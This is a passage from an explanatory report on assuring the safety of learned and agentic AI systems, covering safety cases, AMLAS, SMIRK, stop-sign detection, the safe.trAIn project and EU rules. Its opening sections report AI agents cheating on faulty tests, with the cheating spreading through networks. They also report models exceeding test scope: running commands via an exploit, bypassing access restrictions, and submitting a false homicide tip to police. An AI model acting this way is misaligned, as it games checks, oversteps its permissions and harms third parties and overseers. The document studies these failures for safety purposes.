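If each agent independently cheats with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance that at least one cheats is 15% in a team of 16 and 92% in a team of 256. After the first cheat, the agents are no longer independent, and a failure rate measured on separate agents is no longer a useful estimate. Vaid placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. The cheating did not persist on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

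The 94% figure comes from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that testing agents separately can miss a severe failure that occurs in groups, but they do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

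### Tests that reached real websites

Designers of a test environment can get its operating conditions wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

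In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a page where the Philadelphia police sought information about an unsolved murder, the model submitted an invented tip about having seen someone near the scene. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic more than 11 weeks later.

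Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the testers' instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The list of prohibitions therefore had the same weakness as an operational design domain (ODD) that leaves out a parameter.

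Random selection made such a page likely to turn up eventually. Suppose that one webpage in 10,000 has a form where a false entry could do harm. A tester who looks through 1,000 pages beforehand has a 90% chance of finding none, but 100,000 automated runs would reach about ten of them. Allowing submissions only on approved sites would be safer than listing forbidden actions, because any site that nobody thought of would be off limits, though the test would cover much less of the web. Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

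The misconfigured hacking exercises had failed differently, because their designers believed there was no internet connection. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. These results are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 36%, and that range applies only to this exercise, in which the testers had disabled the usual safeguards against hacking.

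Keeping a test sealed protects outsiders but does not make the test representative of real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correctly describing what the evaluation measured raised its success rate substantially, and a wrong description lowered it substantially. A model's guess about a test's purpose therefore acts as part of the input, and real users' tasks may not prompt the same guess.

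### Contracts between layers

No single check can cover all this, so Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a chain of three layers in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Each layer has a probabilistic contract like Burton's for a single component, and each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. Their example is a care robot that must visit three residents' rooms and bring water if needed.

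| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the agent observes its surroundings | The plan follows the user's intent, the rules and ethical limits | Reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | After sensors report the surroundings, before movement | The agent stays inside its ODD, with suitable limits on its autonomy | Block the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
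| Functional | Continuously during movement | No collision or excessive force | Stop when a resident steps into the corridor |

Bensalem and colleagues argue that these checks need different information, which becomes available at different times. A plan can be checked against the rules before the robot sees a corridor, but nobody can know then whether the corridor will be clear. They also argue that three layers are the minimum. However, their proof counts a single component as having three layers if it makes all three checks at the right times. The proof therefore establishes when to check, but gives little guidance on how many separate components to build.

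If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

This holds even if the layers' failures are related. With 99% for each layer, the system is safe on at least 97% of tasks. An exact version multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O|U} \times p_{F|O,U}$$

Here $p_{O|U}$ is the probability that the operational layer succeeds given that the user layer has succeeded, and $p_{F|O,U}$ is the probability that the functional layer succeeds given that both other layers have succeeded.

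Developers must estimate the failure rates that these formulas combine. Under the simple bound, limiting unsafe tasks to one in 10,000 would require each layer to fail at most once in 30,000 tasks. Demonstrating that rate by the rule of three would take at least 90,000 independent failure-free trials per layer, and developers would have to repeat them whenever they replaced the language model. Steps within one agent's run cannot count as separate trials, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no existing statistical method handles all the dependence in records of such runs.

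They also acknowledge that guarantees under distribution shift remain an open problem. An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. They suggest "robust" contracts, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only in proportion. This requires measuring the size of the violation, which is straightforward for speed or force, but no suitable measure exists for plans written in ordinary language, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

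The proposal covers only single agents. Its user layer checks a plan against one person's instructions and does not certify messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each incoming instruction back to a verified human. This layer might not stop the cheating in Vaid's teams, because the agents copied an example in a shared record without being instructed to.

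## Complete safety cases and the rules they answer to

To get a system approved, developers must use a safety case to convince people outside the project that guarantees like those in Bensalem and colleagues' contracts are true.

One example is the claim that the pedestrian detector misses no more than 1% of pedestrians. Hazard analysis has to show that 1% is low enough. Tests have to establish the miss rates in clear weather and in fog. Measurements of the data have to show that the fog in the tests resembles the fog on the road. Operating records have to show that fog makes up less than about 18% of encounters. A runtime monitor has to detect when the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD). If any of these five claims is false, the conclusion no longer follows. Assessors who are 95% confident in each one may be only 75% confident that all five are true.

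Engineers often draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the assumptions, smaller claims and evidence it depends on.

### What AMLAS asks of the data

AMLAS is a process from the University of York for building such an argument for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and provides a template for each stage's part of the argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version. The table summarises what must be shown about data at each stage.

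| Stage | What developers must show about data |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which environment the data must represent, and which safety requirements the component must meet there |
| 2. Requirements | How accurate the model must be, and over what range of conditions, such as levels of rain |
| 3. Data management | That the datasets are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| 4. Model learning | That the chosen model meets its requirements on internal test data |
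| 5. Verification | That it also meets them on data that played no part in development |
| 6. Deployment | Which inputs the developers expect in use, and how monitoring will reveal that this expectation was wrong |

Verification data should over-represent cases that are difficult but realistic, so the results need the usual reweighting. AMLAS also explicitly assumes that the wider safety process gave the component the right requirements.

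Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet settled how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective. The gap is serious because a team can show that its dataset is balanced without showing that balance makes the component safer. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to choose precise metrics and how to build monitors that keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

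### SMIRK: a monitor that rejects a road worker

SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK's code and data and a full AMLAS safety case for its learned component.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a learned detector checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. If it does, an autoencoder compares that part of the image with the training data. The car brakes only if that part resembles the training data and passes some simple plausibility rules, so these checks can prevent braking but not trigger it. The team wanted to avoid braking for pedestrians who aren't there, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot counteract sudden unnecessary braking.

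The ODD is deliberately limited to single-lane rural roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves at a constant speed. The team wrote 20 data requirements under the four AMLAS properties. For example, the data must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and the box around each pedestrian must be at most 10% too large in any dimension.

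A simulator generated 4,928 scenes using eight human figures and 100 scenes using simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, that represented unfamiliar objects. No figure appeared in more than one dataset. The development data had three adults in casual or business clothes, while the verification data had a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The table gives the main verification results.

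| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, while the results section applies a limit of 3%. Under the written limit, the detector passes on its own but fails once the monitor is added.

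The 3.2% average also hides how much more often the monitor rejects the construction worker than the other two human figures. Adding the monitor raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and the published breakdown implies that 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, or 92%, involved the construction worker. The three figures appear in almost equal numbers of images, so the system must have missed him in more than 8% of his images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker.

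Road workers are explicitly part of the ODD. The monitor probably rejected this one because his clothes differed from those in the training data, so he is a clear example of an unfamiliar input that the detector itself handled well. The system would also continue to reject him, as it does any object it has rejected once.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of test conditions. The car began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The component had recognised both pedestrians, so a component can meet its requirements even when the car cannot stop in time. Correct recognition in all 25 scenarios is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

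All of this took place in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what someone adds to them, so the detector was exposed to very few objects other than pedestrians. The team also switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

### Stop signs and the specification for AI in cars

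*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution (BSI), shows how a developer could follow ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Its example is a component that finds stop signs for a driverless car. Paterson and colleagues use the same example to explain AMLAS.

The car is meant for UK roads. The developers add detail to the ODD description as they learn which conditions affect the component. The six conditions listed are rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. The component must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must report a stop sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

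Hawkins replaces these three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted boxes fit. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs and makes no false detections can score 0.90, but it would fail the 95% requirement. Hawkins notes that developers must justify the threshold, but does not supply the calculation.

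The data requirements have similar gaps. The images must show only signs found on UK roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that the UK does not use, but British signs that Germany does not use are still missing. Germans also drive on the right, so signs will tend to appear on the opposite side of the image from where they would in the UK.

The data must also include examples of every viable combination of the six conditions. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes more than 74,000 cases, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations may be impossible, but many of the rest would need synthetic images. The developers already use generative AI to make more images of heavy rain because they have too few.

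In the test, the selected model scores above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the scale used. Paterson and colleagues call their version of this result illustrative and argue that it supports the robustness requirement only if real fog stays below that level. Checking whether it does would require real images, because in the experiments described earlier, performance in artificial fog did not reliably predict performance in real fog.

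The monitor can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or affected by camera damage before they reach the detector. Hawkins reports no test of the monitor. The example also covers only one pass through a process that developers would normally repeat many times, and leaves out some of the specification's requirements.

### safe.trAIn: a safety case with its gaps listed

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety case for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles on open track. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the project considered it acceptable for the system to fail on 1% of the occasions when it is needed. By the rule of three, showing that the system meets this target would take about 300 independent encounters without a failure. For comparison, the paper cites research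 in which human drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

The train's ODD includes weather such as fog and heavy rain. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a process for defining the ODD and keeping it up to date. The technology association VDE initiated a public specification for the ODD. Thomas and Conrad recommend giving each micro-ODD its own training examples and tests.

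The project derived its data requirements from a list of known weaknesses of learned components. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) break each weakness down into specific problems for the train, then write requirements that are either met or not met. The data weaknesses include wrong labels, unrepresentative samples and a poor split between training and test sets. Experts still have to set the thresholds, because it is often unclear how a weakness in one component affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer also acknowledge that such a list may be incomplete.

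DIN, the German standards body, states on its *safe train* project page that the partners developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. The difference between synthetic and real data is therefore critical, and Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not show it had dealt with that difference sufficiently. The project also could not demonstrate reliable performance in rare corner cases, which would require a dependable detector of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. It did not address uncertainty in the model's outputs.

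These gaps affect the main supports of the argument. Thomas and Conrad list five: suitable development processes, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation. Monitoring relies on methods such as OOD detection, which the project could not show to be reliable. safe.trAIn therefore did not establish that the train would be safe. An assessor can still use its list of unresolved weaknesses to find where the argument lacks evidence, which is hard to tell from SMIRK's list of passed requirements.

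### Voluntary standards and binding law

Developers follow most of the detailed rules about data voluntarily, unless a law, regulator or contract requires them to. The table separates these voluntary rules from binding law.

| Document | Status | What it asks about data or inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022), road vehicles | Voluntary standard | Show that known hazardous scenarios are acceptably safe and that unknown ones are sufficiently unlikely |
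| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Analyse datasets for gaps that could affect safety, and link every data requirement to a safety requirement |
| UL 4600 (first published in 2020), autonomous products | Voluntary standard | Support the safety case with evidence about the data, and measure in use whether its claims still hold |
| Guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) | Guidance, not law | Show that the data are complete and representative of the ODD |
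| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Binding law | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and maintain them throughout the system's life |

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. The standard was still a draft when Borg and colleagues built SMIRK. Its requirement on unknown scenarios depends on the input distribution, since developers have to estimate how often a car will meet a situation nobody has described.

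ISO/PAS 8800 has the most detailed data requirements of the vehicle documents. Developers must plan how they collect, check and maintain each dataset, and must update the data to address problems found in use. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that the specification does not set the safety requirements that the AI must meet. Following it therefore does not by itself show that a failure rate is low enough.

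In aviation, EASA published a first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, but it has no legal force until the agency adopts it. Industry groups were preparing a process standard, ED-324, which Thomas and Conrad reported as overdue in January 2025.

Rail has binding rules on risk but little that is specific to learned components. EU law lets developers justify a risk by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad found no code of practice for safety-critical learned components, and existing driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run on protected tracks. Developers must therefore rely mainly on explicit estimation, which again requires knowing how often each situation occurs.

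Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Article 10 covers training, validation and test data, and requires providers to take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. This requirement is relevant to failures like that of the sepsis model at a new hospital. Article 10 also conflicts somewhat with the advice to balance datasets, because a training set with equal numbers of every road sign does not represent any real road. A provider would have to explain why such a set is still "sufficiently representative" for its purpose.

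Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must take Articles 10 and 15 into account when it makes new rules under the sector laws for cars, trains and aircraft. The two articles do not apply directly to these vehicles, so none of the three safety cases above would have to satisfy them directly. A presentation by safe.trAIn (2025) nevertheless treats the driverless train as a high-risk application under the Act.

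Under the 2024 text of the Act, the high-risk requirements were to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current version.

### Approval once, or continuous revision

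Approval traditionally applies to a fixed product before it enters service. In the safe.trAIn process, an independent assessor must still accept the safety case before the train runs. But the inputs can change afterwards and make an assumption in the safety case false, even if the component stays the same.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes checking claims in the safety case with indicators measured during operation. In its example, an automated vehicle must detect when heavy snow has taken it outside its ODD, and the indicator is how often it fails to do so. Suppose the safety case assumes a miss rate of at most 5%, but the operator compares the vehicle's logs with weather records for 200 snowfalls and finds that it missed 20. The true rate is probably between 6% and 15%, so the assumption is probably false. The operator needs the weather records because the vehicle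 cannot log snow it did not detect.

A safety case may also need revision when operation reveals hazards that nobody had listed, even if the data distribution has not shifted. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. This led the team to re-examine its original hazard analysis.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the revision to be continuous. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, they propose versioning the specifications that connect a system's components and updating them together with the model, its training data, its ODD and the evidence from operation. They acknowledge that certifying a system over its whole life is still a research challenge.

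Frequent retraining makes that challenge harder because each new model invalidates part of the evidence. The hazard analysis and the ODD description may still apply, but developers have to repeat the tests, refit any monitor that relies on the model's internal features and start a new operating record. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) argues that driverless trains need a process for repeated development, verification and safety assessment. Zeller and Schnitzer automate many of the checks, but experts still have to do reviews and interpret some results.

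Automation also can't make up for a shortage of new evidence. If a train fleet encounters 100 obstacles a month, a single version would have to run for three months without a failure to show that it meets safe.trAIn's 1% target. With monthly updates, no version would run long enough to show this from its own record.

Test data also become weaker evidence when reused. A wider Hoeffding margin can account for testing several versions on the same cases, but only if the results for earlier versions did not influence later ones. This is unlikely when developers retrain to correct the errors they found.

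The AI Act offers a partial compromise. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning in use, however, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This could reduce the number of new assessments, but the provider has to predict which changes will be needed.

Operators can often revise the safety case without retraining the component. If fog becomes more common, they can reweight the existing test results to match. If the reweighted miss rate is too high, they can keep the cars off the road in fog. Retraining is easier to justify when operators cannot avoid the new condition or when the correct outputs have changed, as when a speed limit changes.
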